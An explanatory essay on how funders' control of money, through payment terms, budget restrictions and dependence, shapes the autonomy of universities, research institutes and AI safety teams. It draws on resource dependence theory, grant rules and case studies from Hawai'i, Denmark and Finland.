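# How funders' control of money limits the autonomy of research institutions, from universities to AI safety teams

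## What research autonomy means and how research is paid for

Research autonomy is an institution's power to choose its research questions, methods, staff and publications without a funder's consent. The institution may be a university, a national academy, a company laboratory or a charity. A funder is anyone who supplies it with money or other resources, such as a state, a company, a donor, a parent company or a firm that lends it computers. Few research institutions can cover their costs with income from their discoveries, so nearly all depend on a funder, and the funder's terms determine much of what they can do with the money.

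### Which decisions autonomy covers

An institution makes at least five kinds of decision about its research: what to study, what methods to use, whom to hire, how to spend the money, and what to publish and when. It can control some of these decisions without controlling the others, so whether it is independent depends on the decision. A university department with a company contract may choose its own methods and staff, while the company sets the topic and can delay publication for months. A government institute may be free to publish whatever it finds but need a ministry's approval to hire a technician.

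*Autonomy in Public Higher Education* (Taira, 2004), a dissertation on Hawai'i's public university system, starts from Robert Berdahl's definition of autonomy as a university's power "to govern itself without outside controls". Academic freedom, by contrast, belongs to the individual teacher or scholar. Following Berdahl and others, Taira divides institutional autonomy into a substantive part, which concerns goals and programmes, and a procedural part, which concerns administration, including money and personnel.

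Taira interviewed twenty people, some inside the university system and others outside it, mostly in state government. Both groups took autonomy to mean control over administrative matters, above all the budget, and both thought decisions about programmes belonged to the campus. Twenty people's perceptions in one state are thin evidence that a state can manage a university's finances without interfering in its research. The two are also hard to separate, because a procedural rule about who approves new posts can decide whether a research group exists.

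The European University Association (EUA) divides autonomy more finely, into four kinds. Organisational autonomy covers a university's structures, leadership and governance. Financial autonomy covers its ability to raise funds, own buildings, borrow money and set fees. Staffing autonomy covers its ability to recruit, promote and develop staff. Academic autonomy covers fields of study, student numbers, student selection and the content of degrees. EUA scores whole higher education systems on each kind in its Autonomy Scorecard. The 2023 edition, which EUA still lists as the latest, covers 35 systems.

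Latvia scores 90% for financial autonomy and England 89%, while Cyprus comes last at 23%, according to the corrected figures of 2024 in an addendum to EUA's *University Autonomy in Europe IV*. The scores depend partly on whether universities may keep a surplus on their public funding, which 13 systems allow freely, 16 allow with restrictions and 6 forbid. They also depend on whether universities may borrow, which 9 systems allow freely, 22 allow with restrictions and 4 forbid. A university that may do neither, as in Greece, has very little to fall back on when a payment comes late.

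The Scorecard compares national rules, so it cannot show how a particular funder uses its position. According to the addendum's summary, its academic dimension covers teaching but not the choice of research topics or the freedom to publish. A university in a high-scoring country may therefore still have many research groups that study whatever their grants will pay for. The 35 systems compared do not include Hungary, whose Academy of Sciences is discussed later.

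### Checking the money and choosing the findings

Accountability is the duty to show a funder that its money went where the recipient agreed it would go. A funder can insist on this without interfering in the research. Under the US government's rules for federal grants, reprinted in the National Community Development Association's *Part 200 Subpart D* (2025), recipients must keep records of the amount, source and expenditure of federal funds, back those records with documents, compare spending with the budget of each award, and use the money only for authorised purposes. An accountant can check all of this without evaluating the research, for example by asking for the receipt for a microscope listed in the budget.

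Taira, citing the sociologist Martin Trow, holds that accountability by its nature reduces autonomy, even where society has good reason to ask for it. Her examples are American states that began to require performance reports in the 1980s and 1990s, and legislators who took an interest in how much professors worked. A funder that asks for such figures has to choose which ones matter, and staff notice its choice.

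A laboratory's autonomy also depends a lot on how the agreement words the "authorised purpose". Funding for "research on malaria" leaves the laboratory most of its choices, while funding for "a trial of this drug in 400 patients" leaves it few. The auditor does the same job in both cases, so the place to look for the funder's control is the agreement rather than the audit.

The federal rules also allow fixed-amount awards, which relax checks on spending but tighten checks on results. According to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the recipient files no financial reports and the agency does not routinely monitor its actual costs, although the recipient must still keep records for an audit. The agency may pay in parts as the recipient reaches milestones that the two sides agreed on in advance. A laboratory can therefore spend more or less as it likes if it delivers on schedule, which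 suits a survey better than an open-ended question.

### Kinds of money

The table sets out the main forms in which research money arrives.

| Kind of money | What it is | What it leaves to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Block grant | A sum the recipient may divide among its activities as it sees fit | Topics, staff and the split between them; the funder still sets next year's total |
| Line-item budget | A budget that fixes the amount for each purpose and requires permission to move money between purposes | Choices within each line; a saving on travel cannot become a salary without consent |
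| Project grant | Money for one described piece of research over a fixed term, usually after a competition | The proposal and the daily conduct of the work; the funder picks the winners and often the themes |
| Gift | A donation for which the donor receives no service in return | Anything from complete freedom to one named post, depending on the donor's conditions |
| Endowment | Invested capital whose returns pay for research | Most decisions, within the purposes the original donor wrote down |
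| Contract | Payment for a defined service or result | Mostly the manner of working; the client sets the question and may control the results |
| Compute credits | A right to use a supplier's computers up to a stated value, in place of cash | The choice of experiments on that supplier's machines; credits pay no salaries |

Most institutions rely on a mix of funding types, which affect each other. For example, suppose a university with a €10 million block grant wins €4 million in project grants that cover only 80% of the projects' costs. The projects cost €5 million, so the university has to pay the remaining €1 million from its block grant. It has more money in total but €1 million less to allocate freely, because the project funders now influence how that part of the block grant is spent.

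A change in the mix of funding sources can also replace one funder's influence with another's. Taira recounts that between 1980 and 1996, state governments' share of American public universities' revenue fell, while the shares from tuition and private sources rose. Some states also loosened their rules for universities in the 1990s. The universities gained more freedom to manage their own affairs but became more dependent on private money, which raised worries about whose needs they served.

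### One sum from promise to renewal

Suppose a US federal agency publishes a call for research on infectious disease, listing the themes it will fund and offering $3 million over three years, and a university institute wants the money. The agency can steer research through the call without rejecting any proposals, because scientists who need the money will write proposals to suit the call.

The agency then chooses a proposal and makes an award, an agreement that fixes the purposes, the budget and the reporting duties. Who chooses is in dispute. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and 41 other agencies and departments proposed new rules for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposal would require political appointees to review every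 discretionary award before the agency issues it and to make sure that it advances the President's policy priorities, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards, New Compliance Mandates* (2026).

The signed award gives the institute a claim to $3 million, but disbursement, the transfer of the money, is a separate step. Federal guidance allows three methods. With advance payment, the institute receives money before it has to spend it. With reimbursement, it spends its own money and claims it back. eCFR's *§ 1108.410 Working capital advance* defines the third method, in which the agency advances enough for an initial period and reimburses the institute after that. Under eCFR's *§ 1128.215 Payment requirements for institutions of higher education, nonprofit organizations*, recipients of Defense Department grants may generally request advances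 if they keep, or are willing to keep, certain written procedures for handling the cash. Construction may be an exception.

The payment method can affect whether an institute is able to accept an award. Three million dollars over 36 months is about $83,000 a month. If the institute is paid by reimbursement and its claims take two months to clear, it must put up about $167,000 of its own money and go without it until the project ends. A large university can easily cover that amount, but a small institute might have to turn the award down.

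Someone must also approve each transfer. *Points to Consider for Reimbursement of Expenses Under Active Grants*, from COGR, an association of research universities, explains that a February 2025 executive order directs US agency heads to build systems in which the employee who approves a payment records a brief written justification for it. An official can therefore delay or refuse each payment separately.

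While the institute spends, the agency can compare its costs with the budget and ask it to seek permission for changes. It may also be able to stop the award. OMB's proposal would considerably widen the power to do so. An agency could end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest", or suspend one for up to 90 days. According to Mondaq, a recipient could not appeal a termination on these grounds within the agency, which would leave the courts. OMB presents the package as better oversight of public money. Senate Democrats replied that it exceeds OMB's authority and undermines Congress's power over spending, according to the National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). Whether or not it is legal, ending an award because priorities have changed goes well beyond accountability, since the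 institute may have spent every dollar as it agreed.

Mackie's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules* (2026) reports that block grants, formula grants and disaster recovery grants are exempt from the wider termination power. Federal block grants go mostly to states and localities, while research money usually comes as discretionary project grants, which are not exempt. Congress has barred OMB from finishing the rule before December 11 through a stopgap budget law of September 2, 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Some agencies are nonetheless moving to write parts of the rule into their own policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the rule.

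Auditors may review spending after the money is gone. If they find a cost that the rules did not allow, the agency can demand repayment. An audit comes too late to change the topic of the research, but an institute that fears one will tend to read its budget very literally during the research.

At the end of the third year, the institute asks the agency for more money, which the agency is not obliged to provide unless it has promised to. It can let the grant expire without finding fault with the work or breaking an agreement. The staff, whose jobs end on the same date, will have been thinking about this possibility for some time. Their position is usually called resource dependence, which means needing a resource that another party controls and that is hard to replace.

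### AI safety groups and the need for compute

Groups that study how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe are funded in several ways, and some of these don't involve the stages described above. The simplest case is a team inside an AI developer, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 and dissolved in 2024. Such a team is funded from its employer's budget. It normally has no award agreement, and any promise of resources is made by managers to their own staff.

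A laboratory owned by a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, has its own leadership and research programme, and may have safety teams, but its parent still controls its total budget. A university institute, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, draws on grants and gifts, and must satisfy both its donors and the university that employs its staff. An outside non-profit has no parent and usually relies on donations and grants. Some non-profits, such as METR, are outside evaluators, which test a developer's AI models without belonging to the developer. Even if the developer doesn't fund its salaries, an evaluator may need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

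All four need compute, which is the processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. Some safety work is theoretical and needs little compute. But researchers have to run a model many times, under varied conditions, to find out whether it behaves differently when it is being observed. To test whether a training method removes a dangerous behaviour, they have to train one model with the method and another without it.

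As a rule of thumb, a standard language model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token, a word or piece of a word, and about 6N per token in training. For a model with 70 billion parameters on a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a test of 10,000 cases with 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, takes about ten hours, which a small group can afford. Training the same model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens would take that chip about 47 years, or a thousand such chips about 17 days. Researchers can often avoid the cost of full training by studying smaller models or adjusting an existing one, but they then have to argue that their findings also hold for the large models that people worry about.

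A safety group's budget has to cover chips as well as salaries, because more staff cannot make up for missing compute. Compute credits therefore appeal to groups that could not pay the full price in cash. But the credits tie a group's experiments to one supplier's machines, and several of the large suppliers also build AI models or have invested in companies that do.

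## Why dependence on a funder gives the funder power

### Power as the other side of dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of the relation between two parties, rather than something one of them owns, and that it comes from what each needs from the other. A ministry that can close one institute may have no power over another that lives on an endowment. Calling a foundation or ministry powerful therefore means little without specifying over whom.

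By Emerson's definition, an institute depends more on a funder the more it wants what the funder's money makes possible, and less the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. The burden of switching counts as part of the difficulty. He defined the funder's power as the amount of resistance from the institute that it could overcome, and held that this power equals the institute's dependence on the funder. The funder may also need the institute, which gives the institute power equal to the funder's dependence on it. The difference between the two dependences is the stronger party's power advantage.

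Emerson's equation shows whether dependence rises or falls with desire and availability, but not by how much. He left the question of how the two combine to experiment. He reported two experiments on groups, in which people conformed more when they had invested more in the group, and less when other groups accepted them. The results fit the theory, but they come from individuals in small groups, so they are only indirect evidence about institutes that have to pay staff.

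An institute that depends on a funder can reduce the imbalance in four ways. It can give up the expensive research that requires the funder's money, or find another source of money. It can also make the funder value the relationship more, for instance by offering prestige, or band together with similar institutes so that a funder rejected by one cannot simply go to the next. Emerson distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that complying is less painful. Researchers who come to find the funder's themes interesting are more comfortable, but their institute is just as dependent on the funder and just as exposed to its next demand.

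### Importance, discretion and alternatives

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied this reasoning to whole organisations and founded resource dependence theory. Its case studies were of Israeli managers and American defence contractors, who both had to deal with governments. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that three factors determine how far one organisation depends on another: how important the resource is, how much discretion the other party has over it, and how few alternatives exist (Jaquette, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, university lecture).

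A resource's importance has two components, magnitude and criticality. Magnitude is the resource's share of everything the organisation takes in or sells. Criticality is the organisation's ability to keep working without the resource. Nienhüser (2008) points out in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the research, that a resource may be critical even if it makes up a tiny share of total needs. For example, a laboratory that gets a tenth of its resources as compute credits may have to stop every experiment when they run out.

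A funder's discretion over its money is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the accounts. Jaquette gives the example of electricity. Every organisation needs it, but the electric company has little power over them because it cannot simply refuse to sell. Similarly, a ministry that pays universities by a formula fixed in law has less discretion than an agency whose officials choose each project. The termination rules that the US budget office proposed in 2026 would increase agencies' power over grant holders without changing the size of any award.

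Nienhüser reports that Pfeffer and Salancik expected the departments that deal best with an organisation's critical problems to gain power within it. In a research institute short of money, these will tend to be the groups that win grants. Pfeffer and Salancik also expected outsiders who control resources to influence the choice of top managers. A funder with a say in who becomes director may never need to discuss a research topic, because the director will already share its views.

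Complying with a funder's demand also makes further demands more likely, because funders judge their chances partly by whether earlier demands worked. An institute can instead try to avoid demands, for instance by controlling what the funder learns or by creating the impression that it has already complied. Nienhüser notes that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out systematically when organisations comply and when they resist. Their theory therefore predicts where pressure will arise better than it predicts which organisations will give in.

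Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarise the practical advice on managing dependence as a scale of increasingly binding measures: looking for other suppliers, forming an alliance, giving the supplier's representative a seat on the board, and merging. An organisation should try the less binding measures first. Having more funders may not bring more freedom, however, since each has its own wishes. Namalefe (2014), in the opinion essay *A Necessary Evil*, warns that universities in search of new revenue can drift from their missions.

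### An invented institute

For example, a hypothetical institute costs $2.5 million a year to run. One funder pays $2 million, two others pay $0.25 million each, and the institute holds $0.5 million in reserves.

The institute's runway is how many months it can keep operating if its main funder stops paying, which is its reserves divided by the monthly shortfall. Without the main funder, it would be short $2 million a year, or about $167,000 a month, so its reserves would last three months. If one of the small funders left instead, the shortfall would be about $21,000 a month and the reserves would last two years. The institute can therefore risk a quarrel with a small funder far more easily than one with the main funder, because a new grant the size of the main funder's would probably take longer than three months to arrange.

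A concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of income, measures how unevenly the money is spread. The shares here are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Five equal funders would give 0.20, and a single funder would give 1. With five equal funders, losing any one would leave a gap of $0.5 million a year, which the same reserves would cover for twelve months.

Both figures mainly measure magnitude, and they can mislead about other aspects of dependence. If one of the small funders also owned the patient records that all the institute's projects use, and withdrew them, the two-year runway would help very little, because the institute could pay its staff but give them nothing to analyse. The index would also be 0.20 for five equal funders even if they were all agencies of one government and could all stop paying in the same week.

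### Whether to publish an unwelcome finding

Suppose the institute has a finding that its main funder will dislike. The institute expects another $8 million from this funder over the next four years. If the funder left, the institute could raise $3 million from others in that time. The director thinks there is a one in four chance that the funder would stop paying if the institute published the finding.

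Call the money still expected R, the replacement available A, and the chance of losing the funder p. If the institute holds the finding back, it expects to receive R. If it publishes, it gains whatever publication is worth to it, B, and expects to receive (1 − p) × R + p × A. Publishing is the better choice when

B > p × (R − A).

With these figures, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (8 − 3) = 1.25, so the institute publishes only if it values publication at more than $1.25 million. The variables roughly correspond to Pfeffer and Salancik's three factors: R reflects the importance of the money, A reflects the alternatives, and p can be high only if the funder has the discretion to stop. If the replacement rose to $7 million, the threshold would drop to $0.25 million. It would drop to the same level if A stayed at $3 million and p fell to 0.05, so a reliable funder can be worth as much to the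 institute as a large replacement. R excludes money that has already arrived, so paying in late instalments raises the threshold.

The condition treats a one-in-four chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.25 million, which is reasonable for a large university but not for an institute that might close. It also leaves out timing. If an institute has three months of runway, a replacement grant that takes nine months may arrive too late to count towards A. Finally, the condition assumes that the funder would certainly keep paying if the institute said nothing. If the funder might have left anyway, p should be only the extra chance that publication adds.

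The institute's benefit from publishing a finding is hard to quantify, since it includes reputation, staff satisfaction and the staff's sense of duty. But much of a finding's value goes to other people. A result that saves patients $10 million may bring the institute very little, and a director who counts only the institute's own gains will hold back findings that are well worth publishing. The institute can withstand more pressure from its funder if the director gives more weight to patients.

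The director can make this calculation without being threatened. It requires only an estimate of p, which the director can form by noticing that the funder dropped another institute last year after a critical report. Emerson thought of power as a potential that exists even when nobody uses it, and that becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the weaker party doesn't want to give. Here the funder demands nothing, so an investigator who reads every letter between the two will find no pressure. The investigator will also struggle to show that the director withheld the finding out of fear, since a director with weak data would have withheld it too.

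A funder that would never punish an honest result still gets deference, including silence it may not want, from an institute that can't be sure of this. Having good intentions isn't enough to change the institute's behaviour if the funder keeps them to itself, because it has to lower the institute's estimate of the chance of punishment.

### What the funder cannot see

A funder can react only to what it knows, and it usually knows much less about the research than the institute does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal cannot fully observe. Principals often make the mistake of rewarding only the part that is easy to measure. Social Science Space gives the example of a school that pays teachers for test scores, which draws their effort away from harder-to-measure goals such as pupils' creativity. A funder that counts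 publications may likewise get many short papers and few long experiments.

A funder's ignorance also limits how much it can decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several projects that look alike at first, and each can work to learn what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves the agent's proposal as long as their aims are not too far apart, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

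Suppose the funder has formal authority and a 20% chance of understanding the options, while the institute has an 80% chance. The funder makes its own informed choice 20% of the time. The institute's proposal goes through in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and in the remaining 16% neither knows enough to start anything. If the funder hires experts and raises its own chance to 60%, the institute's proposal goes through in only 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. The institute then has less reason to investigate, because the funder needs its proposal only 40% of the time instead of 80%. The funder gains control, but the loss of some of the institute's initiative may leave the funder worse off overall.

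A research institution can also protect its position by withholding information from its funder. Aghion and Tirole show that when a subordinate's preferences differ enough from the principal's, the subordinate does better by withholding information that would help the principal investigate. A funder that asks for more detailed reports may therefore get longer ones without learning much more.

They also describe an arrangement that resembles many research grants. The agent begins work without prior approval, and the principal can stop it later. Stopping it has drawbacks for the principal, so she steps in only when the disagreement matters enough to outweigh them. For grants, reducing these drawbacks should therefore shift real authority towards the funder, even before any funder has terminated anything.

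Expertise helps institutes protect their autonomy, but less than the basic model suggests. The model covers a single choice of project and assumes a fixed wage, so the agent doesn't have to worry about renewal. The hypothetical institute, however, wants another four years of money. Even if it knows far more than its funder about which project is best, it may still propose the one the funder is likely to renew.

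### What the agreement leaves open

An institute's bargaining position can weaken after it signs an agreement, even one that looked fair at the time. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) traces it to Oliver Williamson, who pointed out that some projects require an investment that is worth far less in any other use. If the contract does not cover everything, the other party can wait until the money is spent and then bargain for better terms.

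Suppose the invented institute spends $1 million of its own money on equipment for its main funder's programme, and could resell it for $0.2 million. The agreement doesn't mention who approves press releases. A year later, the funder asks to approve them. Before the purchase, the institute could have left the programme without losing anything. Leaving now would cost it $0.8 million, so it will probably accept any request that would harm it less than that. An institute that foresees this may buy general-purpose equipment instead, or refuse the programme, even when the specialised equipment would have produced better research.

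A longer contract would help only up to a point, because nobody can foresee every disagreement in a research programme. Someone has to decide the matters that the contract leaves open, and economists call this right a residual control right. Hart argues in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that one owner should hold all of these rights in some cases and several should share them in others. When one firm buys another, the buyer's owner then holds these rights over both firms' assets. A company has similar power over its own research group, because it decides whatever nobody wrote down.

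Economists dispute the theory of residual control rights. According to VoxEU, an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to leave the theory out of nearly all his recent work. That dispute is about why firms exist and where their boundaries lie. Explaining the institute's trouble with the press releases takes much less theory, because the institute had spent its money and the agreement did not address them.

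### Tests on universities

The evidence for resource dependence theory is mixed. Nienhüser judges that studies confirm it well. Davis and Cobb are more cautious, partly because the early tests compared industries rather than individual firms. One early test found that firms in concentrated industries shared directors with competitors more often, even though American law had forbidden this since 1914. The finding probably arose because the industry categories were too broad. A single code for chemicals covered DuPont, the drug maker Merck and the cosmetics firm Avon. Pfeffer himself complained that researchers had reduced the theory to a metaphor, and Wry et al. (2013) take up his complaint in *More than a Metaphor*.

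Among later studies of individual firms, Davis and Cobb report one by Riitta Katila and colleagues, which found that young technology companies took investment from large corporations when they needed money badly and had some way to stop the investor from misusing what it learned. Research institutes may choose their funders in a similar way. If so, the institutes that accept money from a demanding funder will often be the ones best able to resist it, and a survey of them will understate the danger the funder poses.

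The tests closest to research institutions concern university budgets. One study of eleven years of data from public four-year universities in the United States found that spending on education and related activities responded clearly to changes in reliance on tuition fees. Kholmuminov, Kholmuminov and Wright (2018), in *Resource dependence theory analysis of higher education institutions in Uzbekistan*, studied 62 institutions between 2000 and 2013. Those that drew a larger share of their revenue from fees spent a larger share on teaching, even after the researchers accounted for other factors.

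The influence behind such figures could also run the other way, since a university that decides to spend more on teaching may attract more students and so collect more fees. Both studies tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in the fee share caused by something that does not directly affect spending. The results are reliable only if that condition holds. Kholmuminov and colleagues also compared each institution with itself over time, so that permanent differences between institutions, such as one university's long tradition of teaching, could not produce the result.

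Spending followed the source of income in two very different systems, which is decent evidence that money shapes what universities do. It is much weaker evidence that funders limit their autonomy. Extra students need extra teachers, so a university that was entirely free to choose might have spent its money the same way. Students also pay separately and in large numbers, so no single student can threaten to withdraw 80% of the budget, which is roughly what the invented institute has to fear. Neither study measured what the universities researched or which findings they held back. A test of autonomy would need cases in which a funder's discretion changed while the amount of money stayed the same, and a record of what the researchers had planned to do.

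### What funders need from institutions

Funders can also depend on institutions, which gives institutions some power over them. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body because nobody else could supply enough of them, while Fisher needed General Motors because it was by far the largest buyer. Funders need research institutes for their expertise. A health ministry may have only one laboratory that can identify a rare virus, and if the ministry closes it, building another will take years.

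This kind of power depends heavily on how hard the institute is to replace. Emerson asked whether people value a physicist above a plumber because the physicist's work matters more or because physicists are scarcer, and he leaned towards scarcity. A unique forty-year series of measurements gives an institute a strong position that ordinary surveys would not, however good they were. The funding is also often a much larger share of the institute's income than of the funder's budget. If the invented institute's main funder gives away $100 million a year, its grant is 80% of the institute's income but 2% of the funder's budget.

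Two organizations can also need each other without having equal power. Davis and Cobb describe a study of company mergers in which Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski measured mutual dependence and power imbalance separately. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely, which they attributed to the stronger firm not wanting to give up its advantage. A funder may need institutes like this one and be glad to keep the relationship going without wanting to make it more equal.

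A funder's need for credibility protects the institute in a different way. A company that pays for a safety study usually wants other people to believe the result, and they have little reason to if they know the company punishes bad news. This gives the company a motive to keep paying after an unwelcome finding, which lowers p. The motive is strongest when the finding is public and the funder's reaction would be easy to notice. It is much weaker when only the institute and the funder know about the finding, or when the funder can wait a year and let the grant expire.

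## Control over what the budget may be spent on

A funder can steer research by restricting how a budget may be spent, even if it never threatens to stop paying. Officials often introduce these restrictions for administrative reasons and may have no interest in what the researchers study, but each restriction still moves a decision about the research from the institution to the funder.

### What each restriction takes over

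A funder that sets the amounts in a line-item budget partly determines the choice of method, since most methods require a particular mix of people, machines and materials. A group with plenty of money for equipment and little for travel will analyse samples in its laboratory, even if it could learn more by visiting the places they came from. The group needs permission to move money between lines, so the funder also decides whether it can act on anything it has learned since drawing up the budget. An AI company can restrict its safety team in the same way by giving it a compute budget that the team cannot spend on salaries.

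A funder that bans carrying money over takes back whatever remains at the end of the year, and so controls the pace of the work. A group cannot save for three years to buy an expensive microscope, and a group whose trial starts late loses the money for the months it missed. Letting institutions keep unspent money does not entirely solve the problem. Morrison (2011), in a doctoral thesis on reserves of unspent money at American public universities, found that they effectively buffered the universities against shocks, but that policy restrictions, internal politics and worry about public perception limited their use.

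An earmark reserves part of a budget for a purpose that the funder chooses. Broad wording leaves the institution more choice, as it does in the authorised purpose of a grant. A senior administrator at the University of Hawai'i told Taira that legislators could legitimately set money aside for a public purpose, such as relieving a shortage of workers, but not for a particular department or campus. An earmark can also affect research that it doesn't mention. If legislators reserve $1 million within a $10 million budget without raising the total, the university has to cut $1 million of other work.

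Some funders approve posts one by one, even after they have approved the money for salaries. This lets them control which skills an institution can hire, and so which questions it can answer. A department chair in Hawai'i described needing more teaching assistants in some semesters than in others, and had hoped that autonomy would let the dean agree to an extra one without a specific position.

Even an institution that may hire whomever it likes can have little control over what its staff cost. Hickey (2023), in *Financial sustainability in a marketised and partially autonomous environment*, examined ten small English universities. Home students' tuition fees, which the government had capped at £9,250 a year, made up 77% of their income on average. Salaries, social security and pensions took 66% of their spending, and a national pay scale and the rules of large pension schemes determined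 most of this. Between 2016 and 2021 the ten universities cut their combined staff by 480, yet their salary bill rose by £18.4 million. England is near the top of EUA's scorecard for financial autonomy, so universities in a high-scoring system can still have very little control over the largest items in their budgets. However, these universities mainly teach, and research grants are a tiny part of their income.

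Funding formulas let an institution spend its money as it likes, but tie the amount to outputs such as degrees or publications. The funder therefore influences which kinds of result the institution can afford to pursue and how researchers divide their results into publications, although it does not choose the topic or method.

### Changing direction in the middle of a year

Britain's University Grants Committee used block grants for decades. The difference between a block grant and a line-item budget is clearest when researchers change their plans. Suppose a group has €1 million a year to study how a virus spreads in hospitals. By July it has spent half the money, mostly on salaries and genetic sequencing, and its results suggest that the virus travels through the ventilation. The group wants to cut back on sequencing, hire an engineer for six months and buy air samplers.

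| Budget line | Left on 1 July | New plan for July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | €300,000 | €340,000 | +€40,000 |
| Sequencing | €150,000 | €30,000 | −€120,000 |
| Equipment | €50,000 | €130,000 | +€80,000 |
| Total | €500,000 | €500,000 | 0 |

The group can start in July under a block grant if its institute agrees, but under a line-item budget it needs the funder's permission to move €120,000, or 24% of its remaining money.

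Suppose the funder takes three months to approve the group's new plan. If the group continues sequencing at the old rate of €25,000 a month, it will have €75,000 left in its sequencing line on 1 October. It still needs €15,000 of that for the sequencing in the new plan, so it can move only €60,000 and can no longer afford the samplers, which cost €80,000. The group could have saved the money by stopping sequencing in July, but then its technicians would have had little to do for three months. If the funder had then refused the plan and also banned carrying money over, the group might have lost the savings as well.

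Most of the difficulty would go away if the group could move 10% of its annual budget without asking the funder. It would then have €100,000 to reallocate in July, enough for the samplers and half of the engineer's time. The funder would still have to approve any larger change of direction.

A block grant usually goes to the institute rather than the group, so the director can refuse a group's plan just as a funder can. It also doesn't protect the institute from a change in who controls the total budget, as when Hungary's government moved the research budget of its Academy of Sciences to a ministry.

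### Hawai'i's lump sum

Hawai'i's public university system gained much of the freedom that a block grant provides. It received a lump sum from the state and divided the money itself. From 1995, the state also let it keep its tuition income, and in November 2000 voters approved a constitutional amendment giving it more autonomy. About two years later, Taira interviewed eleven people from the university and nine from outside it. Both groups understood autonomy mainly as control of the budget.

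People at the university and people in state government had different expectations of what the university would do with that control. Those at the university hoped for relief from procedures that wasted their time. The university could now issue credit cards for small purchases, stop making inventories of minor items and move funds according to its own priorities. People there tended to judge their work by the standards of their disciplines, which are much the same everywhere. Those in state government wanted the university to serve Hawai'i, above all by giving students from every island access to higher education and by training the workers the state needed.

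The two sets of expectations conflicted over teachers, whom the state urgently needed. Legislators believed that the university knew this but was spending money meant for teacher training on other things. Taira heard the complaint "They're reallocating all over the place" several times. Several people at the university replied that low pay and poor conditions drove teachers out of the profession, so training more would achieve little. Some legislators who supported autonomy in principle were tempted to go back to earmarks.

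The state had also lost its most convenient way of influencing the university, which in the prosperous 1980s was to offer extra money for the programmes legislators wanted. Higher education's share of state general funds then fell from 12% in 1992 to about 8.5% in 1997, before recovering to about 12% in 2002. One legislator explained that a budget that barely covers the minimum leaves nothing to entice or punish with. Legislators could still cut the university's basic funding, but that would have harmed the programmes they cared about along with the rest. The state's influence had depended a lot on its ability to add money, not just on the size of its grant.

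When the state gave up control, researchers did not necessarily gain freedom. The faculty union had opposed the amendment. One department chair feared that administrators could now favour some departments over others and that fewer outsiders could intervene. Departments had previously appealed to legislators when the university's budget left them out, but several legislators said they would no longer listen. Weak departments may therefore have been better protected while the state still interfered.

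Taira's interviews suggest that control of programmes did not depend on the amendment. In 1999, the university's regents voted to close its School of Public Health as a separate unit, despite vigils and calls for the president to resign. Most interviewees, including people in state government, thought the decision was the regents' to make. The interviews cannot show whether the university's research changed.

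### Payment for outputs in Denmark and Finland

Denmark and Finland gave their universities more responsibility for their own finances in the 2000s, but tied state funding closely to results. Each university and its ministry sign a performance agreement that sets goals for three or four years, and a formula distributes most of the money. Kohtamäki interviewed seven leaders and administrators at a Finnish university and five at a Danish one for *Performance agreement through the lens of resource dependence theory* (2023).

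Indicators such as the number of graduates and publications determined 76% of state funding under the Finnish formula. The state provided 61% of the Finnish university's revenue in 2018, so indicators determined a little under half of its income. In Denmark, indicators determined 75% of the funding for education and 55% of the funding for research. The state provided 74% of the Danish university's revenue in 2021.

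The universities also compete for a fixed pool of money. If they all publish 10% more papers, none receives more money, but a university that publishes the same number while the others publish more will lose income. So university leaders have a reason to pursue the indicators even if they think them badly chosen. They passed the targets down to faculties and departments and used the indicators to manage their own staff.

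Leaders at the Danish university said that mainstream work tends to grow because publishing on established questions is safer than trying something new. They also said that researchers feel pressure to split up their findings, since several short papers count for more than one long one. If these leaders are right, the ministry influences which questions researchers choose without naming a topic. The pressure on doctoral training was more direct. To meet a target for part-time doctoral students, the university admitted people whose working conditions would make it very hard for them to finish, even though it was short of supervisors.

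The targets also covered research that other funders had paid for, because the ministry counted publications whatever the source of the money. Both formulas also rewarded universities for winning external grants, with a weight of 20% in Danish research funding and 12% in the Finnish formula. When a foundation funds a project, the university therefore receives some state money too, which increases the foundation's influence over which fields grow.

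Kohtamäki interviewed no researchers, so the evidence for effects on their work is second-hand. One Danish leader thought that the agreement made no difference to a researcher, and awareness of it faded further down the organisation. Leaders also pointed to peer review, in which researchers judge each other's work by their own criteria, so the ministry could count papers without deciding what made them good. A formula leaves officials little discretion to punish a particular institute, but it puts every institute under the same constant pressure.

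### Flexible budgets and university finances

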